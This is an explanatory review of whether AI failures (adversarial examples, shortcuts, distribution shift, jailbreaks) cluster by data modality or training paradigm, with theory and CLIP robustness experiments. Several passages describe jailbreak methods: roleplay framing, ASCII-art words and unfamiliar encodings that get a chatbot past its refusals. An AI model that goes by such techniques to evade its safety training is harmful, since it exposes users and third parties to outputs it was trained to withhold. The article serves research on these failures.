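# Do AI safety failures cluster by data modality or by training paradigm?

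## The question and why it is hard to answer

Machine-learning models learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers have documented a few recurring failures in models for text, images, sound and tables of numbers. These failures may depend on the type of data, so that image models share one set of weaknesses and language models another. Or they may depend on the training method, so that two models with similar training fail in similar ways even if one processes photographs and the other processes text. The answer affects whether an expert in its type of data or an expert in its training method should test a new model.

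### Modality and training paradigm

A model's modality is the kind of data it takes in. A chatbot takes in text, an app that sorts photos by who is in them takes in images, and dictation software takes in audio. A bank's credit-scoring model takes in a table of applicants' incomes, debts and past repayments. Some models take in several kinds of data. A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images, and an omni-model handles text, images and audio.

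A training paradigm is the way developers train a model: the objective (the quantity that training pushes up or down), the source of supervision (where the right answers come from) and the sequence of stages. In supervised training, the right answers are labels, usually from people. For example, given a photo labelled "cat", the algorithm adjusts the model until it predicts that label. Self-supervised training needs no labels. The algorithm hides part of a sentence or picture and trains the model to predict the hidden part. Contrastive image-text training, which OpenAI used for CLIP, rewards the model for matching each image to its own caption and not to the captions of other images. Adversarial training adds inputs altered to fool the model, together with their correct labels.

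Chatbots are trained in several stages. Pretraining is self-supervised and uses enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning then adapts the model with a smaller, chosen set of examples. Late in the process, safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people or other models rate highly. A typical credit-scoring model goes through none of these stages. It consists of decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions about the columns in the data ("is income above 30,000?"). An algorithm picks the questions that best separate past borrowers who repaid from those who did not.

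### Four failures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes researchers who caused a classifier to misidentify road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Other researchers made transcription software produce whatever sentence they chose by altering a speech recording so slightly that its sound wave stayed nearly the same.

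A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the situations that matter. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, describes a model meant to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most photos of waterbirds have water in them, so the model learns to rely on the background and then misclassifies a landbird in front of a lake. The survey divides the features of an input into those relevant to the intended task and all the others. A correlation between an irrelevant feature and the answer is spurious, and it becomes a shortcut when the model bases its decision on that feature. Some spurious correlations come from the world, since waterbirds live near water. Others come from how the data was collected, such as when only the waterbird photos have a photographer's signature. Ordinary training doesn't discourage either kind, because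 the images and labels don't specify what makes a bird a waterbird.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The standard example involves ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers rebuilt its test set, as ImageNetV2, from new photos. People do about equally well on both test sets, but *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that most ImageNet models score about 12 percentage points lower on the new one.

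A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what it was trained to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to help a user with a phishing website, then help when the user asks for the same thing as a line in a play.

These categories overlap. The waterbird shortcut causes visible errors only when landbirds appear near water, which is a distribution shift, so one mistake can count in two categories. Vassilev and colleagues also list, among adversarial examples for text, an attack that is also a jailbreak. It draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, which gets a chatbot to give information that it withholds when the word is in plain letters. Any study that finds two of these failures rising and falling together has to check that it didn't count the same errors twice.

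Jailbreaks raise a further difficulty because they presuppose safety training. A credit-scoring model or a bird classifier has no refusals to circumvent. Neither does a language model that has only been pretrained, but it may write a phishing page when simply asked, so being immune to jailbreaks does not make it safer. Part of the clustering is therefore true by definition, since jailbreaks can occur only in models that had safety training. Most of those models take text as input, so jailbreaks also look like a text problem. The NIST taxonomy lists them only under generative AI. Their absence from tabular models is not evidence about modality, because it follows from the definition.

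### Two measures, and what they can compare

Researchers usually report attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the failure it aims at. These rates can be hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison of two jailbreaks on the same language model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The jailbreak with the higher rate had 392 tries at each harmful request, and the published study scored only the most promising response. The other had one try. If each try works independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *k* tries works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works on only 1% of tries would therefore have a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries.

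Someone also has to decide whether an attack succeeded, and this judge, often another language model, makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two systems are equally safe, with α = 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates still come out at 0.60 and 0.46, because the judge's errors lean in different directions. (A TPR of 0.90 with an FPR of 0.30 gives the higher figure, and 0.76 with 0.16 gives the lower.)

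These problems arise when comparing two chatbots, and they get worse when comparing across modalities. An attack on an image classifier is usually limited to tiny changes to the pixels, and a wrong label is easy to recognise. A jailbreak may rewrite the whole request, and people disagree about which answers count as harmful. *Position* (2025), a paper on adversarial research into language models, argues that the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than small image perturbations were. So a 60% success rate against an image model and a 30% rate against a chatbot would not show that the image model is weaker.

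For distribution shift the simplest measure is accuracy on the shifted data, but that mostly rewards models that were more accurate to begin with. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of a model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the shifted data, yet it lost 14 points where the first lost 5. Their remedy is effective robustness, accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's accuracy on ordinary data predicts:

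ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on ordinary data, acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted data, and β is a baseline, the usual shifted accuracy for a given ordinary accuracy. β comes from 78 standard ImageNet models, whose two accuracies fall almost exactly on a line when both are on a logit scale, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). As an invented example, if models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually get 68% on the shifted data and those with 90% usually get 81%, then the first model has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second has −5.

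Effective robustness helps separate causes because it does not simply reward more data of the same sort. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* reports that training on a random subset of the same data lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged. The measure's weakness is its baseline. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the original version uses a single ordinary test set. This works when every model trained on ImageNet, but a model trained on captioned web photos has no special tie to ImageNet, and it is unclear what its "ordinary" data are. Different modalities have no common baseline at all, so a score of five points above the line is measured from one line for photographs and another for film reviews.

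### Modality and training varied together

Even with perfect measures, the question would be hard to answer because developers have historically trained models for different modalities in different ways. For years they trained most image models on labelled photos, pretrained language models on raw text (and later added safety training), and built table models from decision trees. Comparing image models with language models in those years therefore also meant comparing training paradigms. Speech was slower than text to adopt self-supervised training. *Visually Guided Self Supervised Learning of Speech Representations* (2020) describes supervised training as the popular choice for speech tasks at a time when well-known language models such as BERT were already self-supervised.

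This is a confound, meaning that two possible causes vary together, so the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of the other. An invented example shows how large the mistaken effect can be. Suppose supervised models fail 40% of the time and pretrained models 20%, regardless of modality. Suppose also that 90 of 100 image models are supervised and 90 of 100 text models are pretrained.

| | Supervised | Pretrained | Average failure rate |
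|---|---|---|---|
| Image models | 90 models, 40% | 10 models, 20% | 38% |
| Text models | 10 models, 40% | 90 models, 20% | 22% |

The image average is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 38, and the text average is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 20 = 22. Images look 16 points worse even though modality has no effect. The gap disappears within either column of the table, since supervised image models and supervised text models fail equally often.

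Conversely, suppose that image models among the same 200 fail 40% of the time and text models 20%, regardless of training. Supervised models then average 38% and pretrained ones 22%, although training has no effect. Failure rates differ between this case and the previous one only for the 20 unusual models, the pretrained image models and the supervised text models. With so few of them, a little noise is enough to hide the answer, and without any, no statistical method could recover it. Training and modality could also interact, so that a change of training helps a lot in one modality and hardly at all in another.

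Surveys that group models by type have the same problem. *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 706 papers under headings that include vision models, language models, vision-language models and diffusion models. Some of these headings refer to a modality, while "diffusion" refers to a way of generating data by learning to remove noise. A difference between two such groups could come from the modality or the generation method. Model size has also varied along with both.

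Separating the effects of modality and training paradigm requires models that break the historical link between them, and these have become more common. Baevski, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *data2vec*, noted that self-supervised methods differed across modalities because researchers had developed each "with a single modality in mind". Text comes in words that can be hidden and predicted, whereas speech has no ready-made vocabulary of units. Their method therefore trains a model to predict its own internal representation of the complete input from a partly hidden version, and this objective is the same for speech, images and text. Other parts of training still differed. They hid 60% of the patches in an image and about 49% of the time steps in a recording but selected only 15% of the units in a text, and each modality kept its own way of encoding the input. Some parts of training probably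 can't be held fixed while the data change. Tabular foundation models, pretrained on many tables, now break the historical link for tables as well.

### What "cluster" can mean

The claim that failures cluster by modality or by training paradigm can mean at least four things, and each needs a different kind of study.

The weakest claim is that models in a group fail at similar rates. Benchmarks and surveys of many models test this claim, which is the most exposed to the confound. Models can also fail at similar rates while making entirely different mistakes. If two models each fail on 20 of the same 100 inputs, and their failures are unrelated, they would share about 4 failures on average by chance. An overlap of 15 would be evidence that their failures are related, unless those 15 inputs are hard for every model.

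Failures can also cluster in the sense that models in a group fail on the same inputs. Attack-transfer studies test for this overlap by building an attack on one model and trying it on another. A related test gives one model the same content as text, as an image and as speech to see whether the failure persists across modalities.

A stronger claim is that the failures share a cause. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) proposed that many deep learning failures are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning, and suggested that it may affect learning systems in general, including animals. Known cases are consistent with this. Besides the bird photos, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites a model that judged sheet metal by production speed instead of the forces applied, and text classifiers that judged sentiment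 by the distribution of filler words. If Geirhos and colleagues are right, shortcuts may cluster by neither modality nor paradigm. Examples from many fields can't settle this, because they show where shortcuts occur but not how often. The best test of a cause is a controlled experiment that changes only the training or only the input. Theory can predict the result, and case audits can trace a single model's errors to their source.

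Finally, failures may share a remedy, which matters most to someone who has to fix them. Researchers can test this by applying one fix to several failures or several kinds of model. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) does this for two failures of language models, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It treats both as cases in which the wording of a prompt changes an answer that should have stayed the same, and it trains the model to respond to the reworded prompt as it would to the plain one. However, a shared remedy is only weak evidence of a shared cause, because having a person check every uncertain decision will catch errors in both classifying bird photos and assessing loan applications, even if those errors have different causes.

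## What theory predicts

Some theories trace failures to something all trained models share, such as training for accuracy alone, and so predict that the kind of data should matter little. Other theories explain failures by how many numbers the input contains, whether those numbers can change by tiny amounts, and what rules they must obey. These theories predict differences between images, text and tables even when the training is the same. Nearly all of this work concerns adversarial examples. Jailbreaks have a separate theory, based on how safety training works.

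### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary data contain patterns that predict the right answer well but that tiny changes can reverse. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in a photo looks. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

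E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker picks the worst change δ from a set Δ(x) of permitted changes:

E[min y · f(x + δ), over δ in Δ(x)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model will use both kinds.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. They altered each training photo slightly, so that a standard model mistook it for another class, and then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the photos looked unchanged and the labels looked wrong. A new model trained on them still classified 63.3% of ordinary test photos correctly, against 95.3% for a model trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave all photos of the same class the same wrong label, so a model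 relying on visible features would answer wrongly. The new model still reached 43.7%. The alterations therefore contained information about the classes.

The definitions aren't specific to images, so the argument could apply to any modality. It doesn't predict equal failure rates, since one dataset may contain more fragile patterns than another. The experiments covered only images and supervised training. Ilyas and colleagues did not rule out other causes of adversarial examples.

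*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with other training paradigms. On Tiny-ImageNet, another set of small photos, supervised training on non-robust features alone kept about 65% of the accuracy it reached on natural images, while a diffusion model kept only 14%. With robust features, they kept 88% and 86%. Contrastive training and training to fill in hidden patches also made little use of the non-robust features. This suggests that the training paradigm affects which non-robust features a model relies on. However, Li and colleagues extracted the features from supervised models, which gave supervised training an advantage. A contrastive model may rely on different non-robust features that this test would miss.

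### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connected robustness to model size. They measured it by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a model's output per unit of change in its input. If the constant is low, the model is smooth and a small change to the input can't move the output far. Take a model with *p* parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and *n* training examples, each made of *d* numbers. If the model fits the examples more closely than the noise in their labels warrants, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

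√(nd/p),

times a factor for the noise and the closeness of the fit. Fitting *n* examples takes roughly *n* parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about *nd*.

To sketch the proof, suppose the labels are coin flips. In high dimensions a smooth function stays near its average on almost all inputs, so a single function with Lipschitz constant *L* has a chance of at most about exp(−nd/L²) of matching all *n* labels. A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinct functions. For one of them to fit, *p* must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging gives the law.

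The claim that smooth functions barely vary is an assumption about the data, called isoperimetry. It holds for some data, such as points spread evenly over a sphere, but real data may not satisfy it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption and gets the weaker bound √(n/p), which no longer includes the number of inputs, *d*, so the law's connection to *d* depends on isoperimetry. The law's original proof also requires noisy labels, weights that are not astronomically large, and a model whose output changes smoothly with its parameters. It does not cover decision trees, because their output jumps at every threshold.

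Even where the law applies, it gives only a necessary condition, so a large model can still be fragile. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law also does not constrain a small model if training stops before the model fits the noise. They proved the main result for squared error, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later extensions to common classification losses.

The law treats modalities alike only when their inputs are the same size. *nd* is 2 million for 100,000 table rows with 20 columns, and 15 billion for 100,000 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. The true gap is probably smaller, because neighbouring pixels are so alike that images have fewer effective dimensions than pixels. Allowing for this, Bubeck and Sellke gave an estimate, which they called highly speculative, that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time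 had 0.1 to 1 billion.

### Simplicity bias

Geirhos and colleagues proposed that many failures are shortcut learning. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) suggested that models take shortcuts because neural networks can rely on the simplest useful feature and ignore all the others. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. For example, a simple boundary based on colour separates white swans from most bears, but not from polar bears. Shape would work for nearly all of them but needs a more complicated boundary.

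In one experiment, researchers joined a handwritten digit and a photo into a single image. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck, so either half alone was enough to identify the class. After training, they shuffled one half among the test images. Shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the photos made no difference, so the network had learned nothing usable from the photos. In artificial data, the preference for the simpler feature persisted even when that feature was less accurate than the complex ones.

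A bias toward simple features could explain several kinds of failure. A network that depends on one simple feature will fail when that feature stops predicting the answer, as happens with shortcuts and some distribution shifts. An attacker also needs to change only that feature to fool the network. Neither adversarial training nor combining several networks removed the bias on the datasets tested.

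The evidence is limited because Shah and colleagues built the datasets so that they knew which features were simple, and they only conjecture that the result holds more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier work had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, their paper, supplied one and established the bias for networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than current models. Modality still matters under this theory because it affects which pattern is simple. The simple pattern may be the background colour in a photo or a single word in a film review.

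### The number of inputs

The simplest argument that the input matters uses a linear model, which multiplies each of *d* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that the weights are equal and that their squares sum to 1, so each weight is 1/√d. An attacker who raises every input by ε raises the score by

d × ε × (1/√d) = ε√d.

For a table with 20 columns, the score moves by about 4.5ε. A 224 by 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs, so the score moves by about 388ε, or 87 times as far. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, moving the score by only about ε in both cases.

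Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, extended the argument to deep networks. Training usually starts from random weights scaled in inverse proportion to the square root of a neuron's number of inputs. They proved that, with such weights, the vulnerability of many common networks grows in proportion to the square root of the input dimension, almost regardless of architecture. The proof covers only untrained networks, so they also trained networks on CIFAR-10 photos enlarged from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. Vulnerability still rose with image size after ordinary training. Adversarial training weakened the effect and, when strong enough, removed it.

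*High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that, in the linear case, larger images also carry more signal, so the unaltered score grows with the number of inputs too. If every input carries evidence of size *s* for the right class, the score starts at s√d, and the attacker can reverse it only if ε is greater than *s*, however many inputs there are. The linear example therefore shows a danger only if a model gives weight to many inputs that carry little evidence.

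In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result about the best possible classifier. If every pixel of an image becomes a block of *b* by *b* identical pixels, the total change needed to fool any classifier and the overall magnitude of the image both grow by a factor of *b*, so the attack is no easier relative to the image. The rise that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured on enlarged photos must then come from the training, not the images. Shafahi and colleagues also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 photos, which have almost the same number of inputs (3,136 and 3,072). The photo classifiers were far more vulnerable, even after adversarial training, so the variety of the images mattered more than their size.

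Real high-resolution photos contain new detail instead of copied pixels. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 models on photos and AI-generated images shrunk to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels per side. Attacks needed less distortion as resolution rose. For pictures of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool a model on 90% of the images it had classified correctly fell about 6-fold from the smallest size to the largest for one adversarially trained network and 30-fold for another. The number of inputs grew 39-fold, so the linear example with a fixed signal would predict a 39-fold fall. One reading is that the signal grows with resolution, but too slowly to cancel the attacker's advantage.

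Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues left open whether geometry or network architecture causes the trend. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proposed that high-dimensional geometry and a small error rate are enough to produce adversarial examples, and Shafahi and colleagues proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable for certain classes of data. Those proofs require each class to be spread widely over the space of possible inputs. In the 2026 measurements, real image classes occupied a tiny share of that space, and the share shrank as resolution rose. At those values, the proofs guarantee only that the probability of an adversarial example is above some negative number, which is true of any probability.

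### Rules for valid inputs

An attacker usually can't change every input in a table. A loan applicant can't alter a date of birth, the monthly payment has to agree with the loan amount and term, and a yes-or-no column has no value in between. If the attacker can change only *k* of the *d* columns, the score in the linear example moves by kε/√d. With 5 of 20 columns, it moves by 1.1ε, compared with 4.5ε if all 20 can change. In the definition used by Ilyas and colleagues, these constraints shrink the set of allowed changes Δ(x), so a feature that is non-robust under free changes may be robust in a real table. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) makes the same distinction for images, between the number of inputs and the number of directions in which an attacker can change them.

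An attack is also harder to limit to a small share of the input values when there are few of them. Shafahi and colleagues show that if an attacker can change *k* of *d* input values by any amount, a classifier is wrong or can be fooled in at least 1 − 2exp(−k²/d) of cases, for an idealised class spread evenly over all possible inputs. This bound guarantees 95% when the attacker can change 9 columns of a 20-column table, or only 746 of the 150,528 values in an image (0.5%).

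Tables may still be vulnerable, because ε, the largest change an attacker can make without being noticed, may itself be large. A change to a photo has to be small so that people don't notice it, but an applicant who doubles a stated income may arouse no suspicion.

### Discrete text and the search for attacks

Pixels and sound waves can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker with access to the model can calculate which small change increases its error most, make that change and repeat. Text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can only be replaced whole. The same calculation only roughly indicates which token to swap in, and nobody can try every combination because 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁹⁴ sequences.

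Failing to find an adversarial input doesn't prove that a model is robust. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used brute force to find adversarial text inputs that the text attacks of the time had missed. They also found that models that accepted images as well as text were easy to attack through the image. They conjectured that better text attacks would give attackers the same control over text-only models.

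Measured attack success rates can differ between modalities just because the attack tools are better for one of them. Suppose a successful attack exists for 90% of image inputs and 90% of text inputs, but the available tools find 90% of the attacks on images and 30% of those on text. The measured success rates would be 81% for images and 27% for text, and the whole 54-point gap would come from the tools.

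Text may also give attackers less information to control. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) attacked language models through their activations, the continuous values that a model computes from its tokens. These attacks were much stronger than attacks on the tokens themselves, but both gave similar control per bit of input. Controlling one bit of output took about 16 to 25 bits of input, in models whose sizes differed by a factor of about 100. One token from a vocabulary of 65,536 supplies 16 bits, while 4,096 activations of 16 bits each supply 65,536 bits. If Fort is right, part of the gap between text and continuous inputs would remain even with a perfect search, because an attacker controls less information in a short text than in an image.

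### Why safety training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes of jailbreaks. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can bring these aims into conflict, so that the model must disobey a harmless instruction in order to refuse. The second, mismatched generalization, arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse, such as an unusual encoding.

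Wei and colleagues argued that increasing a model's size alone fixes neither conflicting objectives nor gaps in safety training. The objectives conflict because of what the training rewards, and a larger model understands more forms of request that its safety training may not cover. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't follow requests in one encoding, but the more capable GPT-4 could and sometimes complied with harmful ones. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

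Their evidence is indirect because they had no access to these commercial models' weights or training data. They designed attacks based on each principle and found that most worked far less well without the element that was crucial according to the theory. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalization, from attacks that a model resists individually but not in combination.

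*From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey, applies both causes to models that accept images. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) note in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* that what safety training covers depends on the input modality. Mismatched generalization exposes inputs that a model can understand but on which it hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests. The theory therefore predicts that when developers teach a text chatbot to read images, it will immediately understand more inputs, but its refusals will extend to them only if developers add safety training with images or if refusals learned from text carry over.

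A newly added modality should therefore start out easier to jailbreak, and safety training in that modality should close the gap. The gap should be widest in models that read the new input well, since a model can't act on words in a photo if it can't read them. The gap should also depend on the order of training, so a model that had safety training in speech before text would be weaker in text. The competing-objectives explanation gives no reason to expect a gap, because the conflict between objectives is the same in every modality.

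Peláez-González and colleagues add a third cause, lack of robustness, where safety training includes too little of a kind of request for the model to withstand small hostile changes to it. Continuous inputs such as images would make this weakness easier to exploit, so weaker safety on images has two possible explanations. If a harmful request succeeds when typed into a picture, safety training probably didn't cover images. If only calculated pixel changes succeed, the continuous input is the likelier cause.

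### Predictions that evidence can test

Most of these theories are consistent with an image model failing more often than a text model, but they predict different results when researchers change one factor at a time.

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features that depend on training | On the same data, attacks transfer better between models with the same training paradigm | Attacks transfer equally well across paradigms |
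| Law of robustness | A model that closely fits noisy data can be smooth only if it is large enough for its data | Small, smooth models that fit such data closely |
| Simplicity bias | Shortcut reliance and adversarial weakness rise and fall together in neural networks of every modality | Removing one regularly leaves the other unchanged |
| Number of inputs | With the training fixed, vulnerability rises with the number of inputs an attacker can change | No rise once the signal is held constant |
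| Harder search in text | The gap between text and images narrows as text attacks improve | The gap stays the same despite much better text attacks |
| Competing objectives | The same conflict between instructions and safety works in every modality | It works in only one, although safety training covers both |
| Mismatched generalization | A new modality is weak until safety training covers it | Safety training in that modality leaves the gap unchanged |

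## Experiments that keep the modality and change the training

Researchers compare image models with other image models, or speech models with other speech models, to isolate the effect of training. Much of this work began with CLIP, which was far more robust to distribution shift than earlier image models but differed from them in several ways at once.

### Why CLIP was robust

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP and tested it on seven natural shifts. These are sets of images from new sources, such as sketches or household objects photographed from odd angles, rather than edited copies of existing images. A standard ImageNet network made five times as many mistakes on the natural shifts as on ImageNet's own test images. CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ordinary and shifted images by up to 75%.

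CLIP did this zero-shot, meaning without any training on ImageNet. It compared each image with captions such as "a photo of a banana" and picked the best match. When the researchers instead fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's output using ImageNet's labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly, and CLIP lost almost all of its effective robustness. The researchers did not know why CLIP had been robust.

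In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Alex Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness to distribution shift: the number of training images, the choice of images, the captions in training, the captions at test time and the contrastive objective. Earlier work with random subsets had already ruled out the number of images.

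"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" isolates the effect of training on captions by using images that have both captions and labels. It recovers the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photos, then trains the same image network twice, once to match photos to captions and once to predict labels. At a given accuracy on ordinary test images, both versions have about the same accuracy on images from shifted distributions, and neither comes close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

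They also ran the test in reverse, on 15 million captioned Flickr photos that do make CLIP models robust. They first trained a network on the photos alone with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same photo. They then labelled 1.7 million of the photos by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, and fine-tuned the network on those labels. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same photos. Its effective robustness was similar, although it was trained without a language model.

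The wording of the captions at test time made no real difference either. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred combinations of wordings, some with random words added. A few raised effective robustness, but only as much as mixing random guesses into the model's answers would. Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet without captions had little or no effective robustness, which ruled out the contrastive objective as the cause of the robustness.

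The remaining explanation was the choice of images. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP was robust because its training images were more diverse, and that captions helped only indirectly, by letting developers use varied web photos that nobody had labelled.

That argument was by elimination, and the experiments behind it did not vary the diversity of the training data. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested diversity directly by training CLIP models on data with more or fewer visual styles. More styles made the models more robust on clip art and sketches. This held for two types of image network and three base collections of photos, though the gains were smaller on two of the collections.

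Diverse training data may help simply by including images like those in the tests. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that attributes CLIP's generalization to this "domain contamination". A model trained on thousands of sketches faces little shift when tested on sketches. The CLIP paper reported that overlap with its test sets barely affected accuracy, but it checked only for duplicates, so a different sketch of a banana would not have counted. If Mayilvahanan and colleagues are right, the data still explain CLIP's robustness, but CLIP may do no better than other models on a kind of image that is new to it.

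### Larger comparisons and newer models

The best model that Fang and colleagues trained on ImageNet captions alone scored only 31.5% on ImageNet, so they had to assume that the trend would continue at higher accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) avoided this assumption by using only 100 ImageNet classes, which a network can learn well from far fewer images. Every image in its dataset, JANuS, has both a label and a caption.

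Feuer and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network (one that scans an image with small filters), on 2.4 million JANuS images with ordinary supervised training. It matched the accuracy and robustness of a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million captioned images. The comparison favors the smaller dataset, because the researchers picked images of the 100 classes in the test, while CLIP's images could show anything. Even so, a model can reach CLIP's robustness on a limited task without captions or hundreds of millions of images.

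With the objective fixed, average accuracy on four shifted test sets rose from 42% with about 120,000 training images to 70% with 2.4 million. The larger training sets drew on more sources, so the variety of images increased along with their number. These figures are plain accuracy, not effective robustness.

In a second arm, Feuer and colleagues compared over 650 published models. This comparison was uncontrolled, but the models covered a much wider range of sizes and training data. In both arms, more data helped, and more parameters usually did too.

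The controlled arm and the published models gave different results for vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. In the controlled arm, a transformer did worse than the ResNet-50 at every size of JANuS, scoring 58% against 70% at the largest. Among the published models, transformers made up 60 of the 100 most robust, although the collection had nearly twice as many convolutional networks. Feuer and colleagues credit newer designs for the transformers' strong showing among the published models, and note that transformers do poorly on limited data. The two results can both be right, because JANuS may be too small for transformers.

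The results for captions also differed partly between the arms. In the controlled arm, captions never made models more robust. Among published models trained on fewer than 400 million images, captions seemed to help on the 100 broad classes but not on the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes or on dog breeds. Above 400 million, caption-trained models may have an advantage, but the largest of them had twice as much data as the largest label-trained models and usually a different architecture. The controlled arm is better evidence about causes, but it can't establish what happens above 400 million images.

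Feuer and colleagues also objected to the idea that data explain nearly everything. VGG-16, from 2014, classified 25% of sketches correctly, while VOLO, from 2021, classified 55% correctly after training on the same 1.2 million ImageNet images. *CLIMP* (2026) supports their objection with a CLIP model built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. The model's average accuracy on five shifted test sets was only 2 points above that of the best transformer baseline, but on one of the five it beat a CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data.

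In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest recent test of the training objective. They trained CLIP and DINO, a self-supervised method that uses only images, on the same 10 million images, with the same architecture and number of passes through the data. Both models scored about 13 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, with CLIP falling from 65.8% to 53.0% and DINO from 66.4% to 53.5%. Liu and colleagues saw this as agreeing with Fang and colleagues' findings.

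This result is weaker support than it looks, because the study measured accuracy by fitting a classifier to ImageNet's labels, the same step that removed most of CLIP's effective robustness in 2021. In the study's results, OpenAI's CLIP (400 million images) and the original DINO (1.28 million) also both lose 10.6 points. Since the test shows no effect from a 300-fold difference in data, it might also miss an effect of the training objective.

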